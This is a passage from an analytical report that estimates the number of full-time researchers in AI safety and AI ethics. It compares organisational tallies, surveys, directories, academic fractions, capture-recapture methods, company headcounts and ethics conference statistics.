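McAleese gave no ranges in 2025, but the formula from the previous section can provide a rough one. If every active technical entry could be 50% too high or too low, independently of the others, the total would be uncertain by only about 54 FTEs either way, or 9%. But if McAleese's method undercounted every organisation by a fifth of the listed figure, the total would be about 121 FTEs too low. The accuracy of the individual estimates therefore matters less than whether their errors are in the same direction, and several readers thought the estimates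 tended to be too low.

Any check of the table should start with the largest entries. The UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29) account for 210 of the 604 active FTEs. The 38 organisations with five people or fewer account for 128. Anthropic and Google DeepMind need a separate method because their ordinary staff lists don't show who works on safety.

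### Sorting people by job title

McAleese assigned whole organisations to categories such as "research" and "advocacy". In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress, sorted the people within organisations instead. Green-Lowe wanted to show that AI governance had too many researchers and too few people talking to politicians. The count covered only the United States.

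Green-Lowe classified staff using organisations' websites and, to a lesser extent, LinkedIn. Anyone with a title like "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and anyone with a title like "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. For managers, Green-Lowe estimated what their teams did and, where necessary, counted a manager as half a researcher and half an advocate. People who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI governance counted as half-time. Green-Lowe divided support staff between the two groups in proportion to the organisation's mix of research and advocacy, so an accountant at an organisation that did three-quarters research would add 0.75 to the research count and 0.25 to the advocacy count.

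The count came to 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The decimals come from counting some people as fractions. Green-Lowe claimed less precision for the ratio, putting the true figure between 3 and 4.

Several exclusions affect that ratio. Green-Lowe left out government employees, technical researchers, and professors with no tie to a policy institute or advocacy group. Green-Lowe also left out Epoch AI's 22 staff, because most of their work forecasts AI progress instead of analysing policy, and the 10 people at the Center for AI Policy, where Green-Lowe worked, because they seemed likely to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Counting Epoch's staff as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0, and counting the Center's staff as advocates would lower it to 3.1. Some researchers also lobby, and Green-Lowe supposed that they might spend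 a tenth of their time on it and be half as effective as full-time advocates. That would make the ratio roughly 180 to 65, or 2.8. None of these changes brings the two groups near parity, so the finding that researchers outnumber advocates looks fairly safe, even though Green-Lowe was arguing for a position.

Green-Lowe didn't publish the list, so outsiders can't check the individual entries, though people with a specific concern could ask to see it. Some of the organisations prefer to present themselves as mainstream think tanks. Green-Lowe thought this misguided but didn't want a quarrel over privacy to distract from the argument. McAleese's tables, by contrast, were public, so readers were able to find the duplicate row and supply a better figure for CHAI.

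Green-Lowe did mention staff figures for four organisations that McAleese also counted that year, which allows a small comparison.

| Organisation | Green-Lowe | McAleese, technical and non-technical lists together |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 32 | 40 |
| Apollo Research | 20 | 19 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 12 | 5 |
| Epoch AI | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 86 | 89 |

Green-Lowe's and McAleese's counts for the Center on Long-Term Risk differ by more than a factor of two, but their totals are within 4% of each other. Their errors cancel, as described above, though with only four organisations some of that must be luck. The figures also aren't quite comparable, because Green-Lowe's number for Epoch covers its whole staff and the others cover research positions. McAleese's figure for Epoch, 25, is even higher, so either Epoch had hired since Green-Lowe looked or McAleese counted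 some people on both lists.

The overall totals are harder to reconcile. Green-Lowe counts 258 FTEs in the United States, excluding governments. McAleese counts 489 worldwide, including 85 at the European AI Office and the British and American government institutes. Both totals could be right if nearly two-thirds of the world's non-government governance work happens in the United States. Otherwise, McAleese's list is probably missing a fair number of Americans.

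### Newer figures

Nobody appears to have published a full organisational tally since September 2025. The closest thing is a guess made in an argument on LessWrong. In June 2026 a post there called *PSA* argued that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions it listed were the Alignment Research Center, a new group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. It classed most other safety work, such as evaluating models' capabilities or controlling models that might be misaligned, as indirect. One commenter thought this far too strict and guessed that "a few hundred people" did direct alignment work.

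McAleese's table is compatible with the commenter's guess. Of its 604 active technical FTEs, 100 are at organisations in the "evals" category and 11 at those in the "AI control" category, which leaves 493. The post's stricter definition would leave far fewer, since McAleese counts only 4 people at the Alignment Research Center.

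## Estimating the safety researchers that organisation lists miss

McAleese's 2025 tally counts only people whose employer turns up in a search for safety organisations. The CHAI researcher who objected that this misses many academics expected similar gaps elsewhere and suggested checking Chinese research institutes first. The technical list has one Chinese group, at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 active FTEs. Another reader thought McAleese had left out dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work, and a third pointed to a very large social-science literature on governing AI.

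McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy for the size of the field, and considered adding an "other" category for researchers who divide their time. That category would still leave out people who work on safety full-time but call it something else.

The 2025 tables have no "Other" row. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) had one, which added 80 technical people to the 197 at listed organisations. The same proportion in 2025 would add about 245 FTEs to the 604, making about 850. This estimate might count some people twice, because the 2025 list has separate rows for MATS and a few individual researchers, who would have gone under "Other" in 2022. It would also miss most of the people the objection is about, since the 80 were counted from the Alignment Forum, where many academics have never posted.

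A commenter on LessWrong used McAleese's revisions to estimate how many researchers the count misses. In 2022, McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 technical researchers were working in 2016, but the 2025 version raised that figure to more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if each revision adds people who had been working on safety all along, the current count is probably also too low, and the true number could be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But McAleese had also changed the method for reconstructing earlier years, which raised the old figures without identifying anyone new, so the commenter's correction is probably too large.

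McAleese suspected an undercount well before the second tally. About eighteen months after the first, in a reply under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese projected that the 400 had grown to about 580, but added that safety work in universities had probably grown faster than the new organisations and that the true number could be much higher.

### Scaling up from a survey

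A survey can reach people wherever they work. McAleese mentions a survey-based figure of 450 people working on AI safety among about 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists in 2021. This figure probably comes from a calculation in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which gives 430 people for 2019.

The calculation multiplies the estimated number of highly engaged effective altruists (about 2,300) by the share of the most engaged respondents to the 2019 EA Survey who said they were working on AI (18%). These rounded figures give 414, and the published 430 comes from less rounded inputs.

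Respondents could name several areas, so 80,000 Hours rescaled the answers to add up to 100%. In an invented example, 100 respondents tick 150 boxes between them, 27 of them for AI. The rescaled share is 27/150, or 18%, although 27% of the respondents do some work on AI. Applied to 2,300 people, the two shares give 414 and 621. The lower number is close to a count of FTEs only if people divide their time evenly between the areas they tick. Gavin Leech, who wrote *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, also tried starting from all effective altruists, but he added a filter for the share of time they spend on safety because the field has many hobbyists.

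The size of the population is uncertain too. In October 2021, 80,000 Hours added a correction to its article saying that 2,300 people would rate their engagement at 4 or 5 out of 5, not at 5 alone. The body of the article still gives 2,300 for the fives and 6,500 for the fours and fives together. The share working on AI was about the same in both groups, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the population figure. Applying 18% to 6,500 people gives 1,170.

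The estimate also depends on who answers the survey. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, part of its analysis of the EA Survey, warns of high non-response that probably differs between groups, and of a hidden population that keeps changing. No complete list of effective altruists exists to check the respondents against. If people working on AI had been twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of about 10% would have appeared as 18%, and the real number of them would have been about 230.

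Newer surveys don't help much, because none seems to combine a question about current safety work with a known response rate. The 2020 EA Survey dropped the question about current work. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* has about 1,850 responses and puts AI risks among the top-rated causes, but respondents were rating how many resources each cause should get, and people who rate AI risks highly may work in other fields.

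A survey of effective altruists could find independent safety researchers and people doing safety work at ordinary companies, but only if they identify with the movement. Even a perfect survey of this kind would miss a professor in Beijing who works on AI safety but has never heard of effective altruism. To reach people like her, an estimator could survey a defined list, such as everyone who published at a large machine-learning conference in a given year, and ask what share of their time they spend on each problem. The estimator would then at least know the response rate.

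### Directories of names

Rice's *AI Watch* listed 7,982 positions as of its last update in May 2023. They represent fewer people, because one person can hold several positions; Paul Christiano appears under nine organisations.

The directory is both too broad and too narrow for a headcount. It lists 326 people under OpenAI, including board members such as Reid Hoffman and Helen Toner, while McAleese put the company's safety staff at about 30 in 2022. People who don't work on safety are hard to filter out, because Rice doesn't classify how 7,156 of the positions (90%) relate to safety.

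Another problem is that the end date is blank for 5,819 positions, or 73%. A blank can mean that someone still works there or that nobody recorded when they left. Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, is still listed under two organisations, as a former adviser or associate would be. That is reasonable in a record of everyone ever involved, but not in a count of current researchers.

The directory also lacks many people who should be in it. In late 2022, a commenter on McAleese's first tally could not find the Alignment Research Center, Conjecture, Apart Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI there. Several well-known independent researchers, such as John Wentworth, were missing too. The directory lists 801 positions that started in 2021 but 397 that started in 2022, although six of the technical organisations in McAleese's table began in 2022. The fall probably reflects slower data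 entry, since the site relies on volunteers and one main funder.

Extra names in a directory raise its total and missing names lower it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. A directory is more useful for checking names against another list than for estimating the total.

### Taking a fraction of academia

Leech's method estimates what share of academic AI work helps with long-term safety, so it doesn't need a list of names. To avoid double counting, Leech left university groups such as CHAI out of the academic figure and counted them with the dedicated safety organisations, which did perhaps a third of their work at universities. Adding an academic fraction to McAleese's 2025 list requires the same adjustment for the university groups already on it.

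In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech concluded that academics contributed at least the same order of magnitude of safety work as the dedicated groups, even after the 80% discount. Leech considered this estimate cautious because it left out companies and every academic outside technical AI. But Leech also warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs, and described its range for the academic contribution as vast.

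As a rough check, Leech looked for examples and found nine notable academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from how they behave. One critic said that two other contributions Leech had named, both from dedicated safety groups in a single year, seemed more important than the nine. If so, the 80% discount was too small. Leech answered that the nine were just the ones that had come to mind, which is fair, but it also means the examples can't confirm the model.

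Another commenter thought research might lose as little as 10% of its usefulness when the researcher doesn't know about the catastrophic risk it might prevent, but wouldn't be too surprised by a loss of 98%. In the earlier worked example, the relevant share was equivalent to 2,340 academics before any discount. A 10% loss leaves about 2,100, which would make academia the largest part of the field, while a 98% loss leaves 47, about the size of one big safety organisation.

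A single fraction can also hide large differences within a subject. One commenter, who worked on putting AI into hospital radiology clinics, thought Leech had missed a great deal of industrial work on making systems robust. They also believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did nothing to show how the models work, and so had no bearing on existential safety. If they are right, an estimator who treated all of that research as relevant because of its title would overcount it by at least a factor of ten.

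Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems a reasonable verdict on the claim that academia contributes something, but a headcount depends on the numbers.

Sampling papers would improve these estimates. Someone could draw 500 academic AI papers at random and have two people separately judge whether each bears on catastrophic risk. If 2.6% of papers are relevant, as in the worked example, the sample should contain about 13, give or take 7. For 90,000 academics, that implies roughly 1,100 to 3,600 safety researchers before any discount. The range is still wide, and the two judges would sometimes disagree, but other people could check their decisions.

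### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works on lists of people. If one list has n₁ names, another has n₂, and m names are on both, the estimated size of the whole group is:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m/n₂, should be about the same as the share of the whole group that the first list includes.

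Leech mentions two lists that would suit this: the 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and the roughly 110 researchers in a review of 2019's safety work by a forum writer called Larks. Nobody seems to have published the overlap. If 50 names were on both lists (an invented figure), the first would contain 45% of the second, and the estimate for the whole group would be 94 × 110 / 50, or about 207 people. With 70 names in common it would be 148, and with 30 it would be 345.

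The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make anyone more likely to be on the other. That is almost certainly false in AI safety, because someone at a well-known safety organisation is more likely both to post on the Alignment Forum and to appear in a review of the field. This inflates the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low. The next example, also invented, has 1,600 researchers, half of them at safety organisations.

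| | People in the field | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At safety organisations | 800 | 560 | 200 | 140 |
| Elsewhere | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 1,600 | 600 | 240 | 142 |

Using only the totals gives an estimate of 600 × 240 / 142, or about 1,014, which is nearly 600 people too low. Calculating each row separately gives the right answer, 800 for each. But the second row's estimate depends on only two shared names. By chance there could have been three, which would give an estimate of 533, or one, which would give 1,600. So the method is least reliable for the people that organisation lists miss, unless both lists contain a good number of them.

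Names that don't belong on a list cause the opposite error. If 60 of the 600 people on list A had left the field and appear on no other list, they would raise the estimate by about 11%, because they lengthen the list without adding to the overlap. AI Watch would need a lot of cleaning before anyone used it this way. The result is also a headcount, so it can't simply replace a figure in FTEs.

The formula can be roughly applied to McAleese's first tally. Of the roughly 45 people with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022, about 37 worked at listed organisations. McAleese estimated that those organisations had 76 non-technical FTEs. The formula gives 76 × 45 / 37, or about 92, compared with the published 86. The agreement is encouraging, but the 76 was an estimate of working time, not a list of names. People who choose that tag are also probably more likely than other governance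 researchers to work at a listed organisation.

In an afternoon, someone could take a random 50 of the 300 or more people who now have the tag, remove those who don't work on catastrophic risk, and check the rest against the current list. This would show roughly how much of the non-technical side McAleese has missed, although it wouldn't find researchers who use a different tag or have no profile.

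### Hilton's combined estimate

Hilton based the 2023 figure of about 400 FTEs on three of these sources: a directory, an academic fraction and an organisational tally. Each input had its own 90% confidence interval.

| Input | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech's method, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
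| McAleese's 2022 tally, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |
| Geometric mean | about 312 | about 107 |

For the AI Watch row, Hilton looked at how many staff and researchers the directory gave for each organisation and judged how many FTEs worked directly on existential risk, rather than using the raw names. For the second row, Hilton took Leech's list of organisations, changed the academic fractions to fit a narrower definition, and added a similar estimate for academics outside computer science.

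The three estimates partly share the same sources of error, so having all three helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hilton applied the same inclusion rules to all three, so if those rules were too strict, all three are too low. Hilton also changed some of McAleese's categories to match the other two estimates. Leech had already consulted AI Watch in 2020 when estimating the field's size, and all three inputs contain many of the same organisations. A group that nobody thinks of as a safety group would be missing from both AI Watch and McAleese's tally.

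The width of the range depends on whether the errors are independent. Hilton assumed that they were roughly lognormal, meaning that an estimate is about as likely to be half the true figure as double it. On that assumption, the combined range for technical researchers would be about 156 to 533 if the three errors were independent and about 101 to 818 if they all moved together. Adding governance researchers, calculated the same way, gives about 220 to 715 with independent errors and 145 to 1,080 with fully dependent ones. Hilton's published range, 200 to 1,000, is nearer the second at the top end, which seems sensible.

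Hilton's average also combines estimates that cover different groups of people. Only the second row tries to include academics outside the listed groups. The geometric mean of the technical estimates is 312 with that row and 229 without it, while the row alone gives 580. If most of the gap between 229 and 580 comes from those academics, the average includes about a quarter of them, so it doesn't represent the field either with or without them. Publishing both totals would have been clearer, roughly 340 without the second row and 680 using only that row.

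Hilton estimated the number of people in complementary roles separately, again from AI Watch. For organisations with enough data, Hilton compared the number of researchers in 2022 with the number of staff, then used the average ratio to estimate support staff across the field, which gave a mean of 770. The lower end of Hilton's 90% interval, 2 FTEs, can't be right, because McAleese found two support staff on the website of AI Impacts alone, a research group with two researchers. The upper end, 2,357, is harder to rule out, but AI Watch includes a company's board members, which makes it a poor guide to how many support staff a safety team needs.

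Hilton spent about two days on the estimate of 400, compared with three or four hours on the earlier estimate of 300, and stressed that the increase reflected a better method, not a notable change in the number of researchers. Hilton also doubted that more work would change anyone's decisions, because the field was small either way. That is a good argument for someone choosing a career, but not for someone comparing safety with ethics, because leaving out most academics on one side could badly distort the comparison.

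### From 1,000 to a few thousand

80,000 Hours published its newest figures without doing a new count. It bases its figure of 1,000 for alignment and control on McAleese's tally, so agreement between the two is no evidence that either is right. Qureshi's "few thousand" is a judgement, and she doesn't show a calculation.

A reader asked Benjamin Todd, the 80,000 Hours co-founder behind one of the 2022 estimates, how many people work on each kind of risk. Todd was "pretty confident", from knowing the organisations, that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands. Todd added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, but that these hadn't been published.

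| Figure | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 (2023) | FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI | Hilton's average of three estimates |
| About 1,100 (2025) | FTEs at listed safety organisations | McAleese's tally |
| About 1,000 (2026) | People researching alignment and control | 80,000 Hours, citing McAleese |
| A few thousand (2026) | People focused on the most important risks from AI | Qureshi's judgement |
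| Thousands | People working on misalignment | Todd's judgement |

These figures can nearly all be true at once. Hilton's is more than two years older than McAleese's second tally and is based on a stricter rule. The larger figures are headcounts and include people whom McAleese's list leaves out.

McAleese counts 1,104 active FTEs, 604 technical and 500 non-technical. If, hypothetically, each of these is one person, and people outside the listed organisations do half as much work in total (552 FTEs) while spending half their time on it, they add another 1,104 people, for a total of about 2,200. One person could therefore report 1,100 and another a few thousand without either having made a mistake.

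A broader list of risks probably explains less of the difference. For example, Qureshi includes the danger that a small group will use AI to seize power, but 80,000 Hours thinks only tens of people work directly on that problem. Most of the extra people would have to be part-timers, academics and employees of organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety.

Todd's figure of "thousands" is harder to reconcile with the 1,000 for alignment and control. The two conflict if they count the same group. They are compatible if "thousands" includes policy staff, support staff and people who work on the problem part-time, while the 1,000 covers only dedicated researchers.

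There are three rough guesses at how many technical FTEs the lists miss. Carrying over the 2022 "Other" row gives about 245. The LessWrong commenter's correction gives 300 to 600. The gap between Hilton's academic estimate and the average of the other two is about 350, for 2022. These figures look fairly consistent, but two come from McAleese's own tallies and the third rests on Leech's guesses about academia. A published estimate could reasonably read "about 600 technical FTEs at listed organisations, and perhaps 250 to 600 elsewhere", which keeps the two numbers separate so readers can see which one comes from a list.

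## Counting safety and ethics staff inside AI companies

McAleese's lists include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but outsiders can't easily check how many people work on safety at each company. In the 2025 tally, the three companies have 105 FTEs combined. Six months later, a Bloomberg columnist reportedly counted 373 safety staff at the same three companies and xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. Using that figure instead would raise the field's total by about a quarter.

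University groups usually list their members on a website, but AI companies seldom publish even a number. One partial exception is Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, wrote in 2023 that nearly 350 people there worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for the public to track, none of which is the number of safety staff: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

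Job titles don't help much, because one "research engineer" may study deception in models while another makes training faster. Some people also do safety work inside product teams, such as testing a chatbot for dangerous answers before release. Organisation charts change too. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader, Mia Glaese, in July 2026. The company had now moved its safety staff under a research lead twice in under two years. Counting everyone who reported to Glaese would include many researchers who don't work on safety.

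### Olson's 373 and McAleese's 105

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, described the staffing figures as a rough estimate. Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees at the four companies, or 3.4%. According to Mentat, the count has no stated method or definition of a safety role. This makes it weaker evidence than McAleese's published table.

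Mentat adds that other reports put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures are consistent with the total of 373, which isn't certain, the remaining 170 or so work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Company | Figures in Mentat | McAleese, technical | McAleese, governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 | 15 | 10 |
| Anthropic | about 170, together with Google DeepMind | 40 | no entry |
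| Google DeepMind | included above | 30 | 10 |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | no entry | no entry |
| Total | about 373 | 85 | 20 |

OpenAI accounts for most of the disagreement. Its two figures differ by a factor of eight, while the combined figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ by a factor of about two.

Replacing McAleese's 105 with 373 raises the total for the field from 1,104 to 1,372 and the companies' share from about 10% to 27%. The technical total could rise more, from 604 to 892, if all 373 people did technical work, although some of them probably work on policy.

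Hiring can't explain much of the gap. Even if these companies had doubled their safety staff in the six months between the two counts, McAleese's count of 105 would have risen only to 210. The rest of the gap must come from different definitions or error.

When a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* asked why the entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, McAleese said they covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. McAleese acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. If 300 product engineers each spent 5% of their week on safety, they would add 15 FTEs, as many as the whole technical entry for OpenAI. The entries may be too low even as counts of full-time teams, since one commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

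Olson seems to have had a wider range of harms in mind. The column opens with AI's errors, its effects on mental health, and the race between companies. A count on that basis could include staff who deal with scams, self-harm or child exploitation, whom most safety headcounts exclude. Mentat lists alignment research, trust and safety, policy, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as different jobs that a "safety" count might combine.

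For work on catastrophic risk, 105 looks too low and 373 probably too high. The total could still exceed 373, because that figure covers only full-time staff. Until a company publishes its own figure, it is better to give the company total as a range of roughly 100 to 400 than as either number.

People have already applied the number beyond the four companies. Olson wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) extended this claim to the whole field, though McAleese's lists include about 1,000 full-time equivalents outside these companies.

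The 3.4% share can also fall when nobody leaves. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Evans (2026) cites. If the other three companies had stayed the same size and none of the new hires had worked on safety, the share would have fallen to about 2.6% with the same 373 people. That drop matters to someone asking about a company's priorities, but the relevant figure for a headcount is 373.

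### Professional profiles

The best-known figures for company ethics staff come from Revelio Labs, a firm that compiles workforce data from sources such as online professional profiles. Its *Self-Regulation in AI* (2023) found that 3.23% of OpenAI's AI employees worked in ethics and policy positions, the highest share among the large companies it compared. Fewer than 20% of companies investing in AI had a dedicated ethics team.

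Revelio Labs doesn't explain which titles it counted as ethics jobs or whom it counted as an AI employee. The ethics groups were small, so moving a few policy staff in or out of the category would have changed the percentages noticeably. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time. Even if all of them had counted as AI employees, its reported 3.23% would have amounted to only about 25 ethics staff. The article's summary also contradicts that percentage, because it puts OpenAI among the companies with fewer than three ethics staff per hundred AI employees.

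The 3.23% and Olson's 3.4% measure different things. Revelio Labs divided the number of ethics and policy staff by the number of AI employees at one company in 2023, while Olson reportedly divided the number of safety staff by the number of all employees at four companies in 2026.

Ethics staff also seem to be spread across more companies in smaller groups. Revelio Labs found that fewer than 5% of companies with large AI teams had more than five ethics experts. If, hypothetically, 150 out of 1,000 companies each had three ethics experts, there would be 450 in total, more than Olson's total for safety, and a list of the best-known AI companies would miss nearly all of them. Researchers could use profile data to find these people, provided they published the list of job titles and checked a sample by hand.

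Profiles go out of date quickly at fast-growing companies. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023. The share of staff working on safety in January would have been a very unreliable estimate of the share in December.

### Job advertisements

Companies do publish their vacancies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected them in early March, two weeks before Olson's column, for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, respectively. Denain and Hutcheson give no separate share for safety.

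Their figures for OpenAI allow a rough estimate of the number of research openings. The company had 21 openings for chip development, which were 3% of its listed roles, so it had around 700 openings in all and about 50 in research. Safety research would account for some of those 50.

*Trust and safety*, on the other hand, is a large category. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous analysis of job listings from May, found 58 such roles at OpenAI. These jobs usually involve stopping people from abusing a product. This work overlaps with preventing catastrophic misuse, but much of it concerns fraud, harassment and illegal content. A search of the listings for "safety" would have returned more openings than OpenAI had in all of research two months earlier. Different definitions of safety work could lead one person to count 200 safety staff at the company and another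 to count 25.

Vacancies can't simply be added to a headcount in any category. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that a single listing may lead to ten hires or none. A company replacing five departing researchers posts the same advertisements as one adding five.

### Authors of company papers

Publications are at least evidence of completed work. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety research over time. Anthropic's share fell clearly, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly.

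Commenters found serious problems with this as a measure of effort. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site that Finke hadn't included, so at least part of the fall may come from where the company publishes. Google DeepMind releases a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. Companies also keep most of their research on improving language models secret but publish their safety results more freely, so safety's share of published work could be far higher than its share of staff.

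That secrecy is less of a problem for someone who wants the number of safety researchers and doesn't need the share. Finke suggested using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors. An estimator could go further and count the authors by name:

1. Collect a company's safety papers from one year.
2. List the authors and remove repeated names.
3. Remove anyone who works somewhere else.
4. Estimate how much time the rest spend on safety.

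Suppose 20 papers have 12 authors each, for a total of 240 author credits. Removing repeated names might leave 110 people, and removing outside collaborators might leave 70. If 40 of those work on safety full-time and the other 30 spend a fifth of their time on it, the 70 people amount to 46 full-time equivalents (FTEs). These numbers are invented, but they show why an estimator shouldn't treat author credits as staff.

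The list would still miss people who write policy, test models before release or run monitoring systems without publishing. It would also include some people who had left. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the investment firm SignalFire, Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. If safety researchers move in similar patterns, an old author list will put some of them at the wrong company.

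### When a company closes a team

When a company closes a team, it often moves the members elsewhere in the company, so a closure doesn't necessarily reduce the headcount. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern of Meta, Google and Twitter hiring idealistic people to build safeguards into products. Several companies later broke up such teams, and what happened to the staff varied a good deal.

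| Team | Date | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | The company laid off nearly all of them |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | October 2022 and March 2023 | A team of about 30 at its peak in 2020 shrank to about seven, mostly through transfers, and then closed |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Most moved to generative AI products |
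| OpenAI, superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders resigned and the company disbanded the team |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | February 2026 | The company reassigned all seven members |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026 | Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, apparently with no job losses |

Twitter's cuts clearly removed ethics jobs, though some of the people who held them may have found similar work elsewhere. The changes at Microsoft and Meta are harder to count, because a fairness researcher who moves to a product team may or may not keep testing for bias, and it's impossible to tell which from the announcement of a transfer.

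It is disputed whether OpenAI closed Preparedness, its team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that the Financial Times had reported the closure, and later added the company's denial. The two accounts mostly agree about the work, which OpenAI has divided by subject, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Either way, the number of safety staff probably stayed about the same, but an estimator who relied on team names might have dropped the whole team from the count. The team's former head moved on to study AI that improves itself, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story. Most headcounts would still include that work.

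OpenAI's mission alignment team had the job of keeping the company's development of general AI true to its founding aim of benefiting humanity, as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* explains. Closing the team could have lowered a safety count by anywhere from zero to seven people, depending on whether the team had qualified as safety staff and what its members did next. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", a role that might count as strategy research. IT之家 reported that he had left the company by August, so a count could reasonably have included him under OpenAI in March but not in September.

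Individual departures also need careful counting, because a researcher who leaves one company may join another. Jan Leike, who led superalignment at OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever, went on to Anthropic, so his departure reduced OpenAI's count but not the field's. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, told colleagues that he planned to study poetry, which would reduce the field's total by one.

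Headcount can also overstate how much work a team can do while the team still exists. Superalignment lasted less than a year, and OpenAI never gave it the resources it had promised, according to Fortune (2024). Its researchers would have counted as full-time throughout, however little computing power they had.

Most of these teams were small enough to trace every member. The mission alignment team, for example, had seven people. An estimator could save the list of names before a reorganisation, look each person up six months later, and record whether they still do the same work, do it for another employer or have stopped.

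## Counting the AI ethics and fairness community

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on AI ethics and fairness. The available evidence is conference records, a few staff figures and two studies that sorted thousands of papers into safety and ethics. If safety includes general work on making AI reliable, the two communities look about the same size. If safety means only work on highly capable systems, ethics researchers published roughly twice as many conference papers as safety researchers between 2020 and 2025.

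### Why nobody has counted it

Ethics researchers have had less reason to count themselves. Effective altruists counted safety researchers to judge how neglected the problem was. Ethics researchers usually argue from harms that have already happened, and the strength of those arguments doesn't depend on how many people make them. Both communities complain of too little investment, but only the safety community seems to have backed up the complaint by counting its researchers.

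The ethics community is also harder to count because many of its members work inside larger institutions. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researchers head to FAccT 2026* (2026), the institute's staff took four papers and a workshop to that year's conference. Counting the whole institute would include people who study other things, but excluding it would miss everyone who worked on those papers. The same problem applies to law schools and sociology departments. In civil society and company compliance offices, people may work full-time checking software for discrimination without publishing anything or calling it research.

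Even the ethics researchers who publish at computer-science conferences are loosely connected. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced who had written papers with whom. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, and only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. Someone counting ethics researchers by starting from a few well-known ones and repeatedly adding co-authors would therefore miss much of the community.

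### FAccT and AIES

The two main ethics conferences publish figures on their papers and reviewers. The table uses FAccT (2025), FAccT (2026) and AIES (2025).

| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Reviewers and senior reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2024 | 725 | about 175 | not given |
| FAccT 2025 | 812 | 218 | just over 800 |
| FAccT 2026 | 985 | 325 | 766 |
| AIES 2023 | 237 | 68 | 139 |
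| AIES 2024 | 468 | 150 | 219 |
| AIES 2025 | 748 | 238 | 690 |

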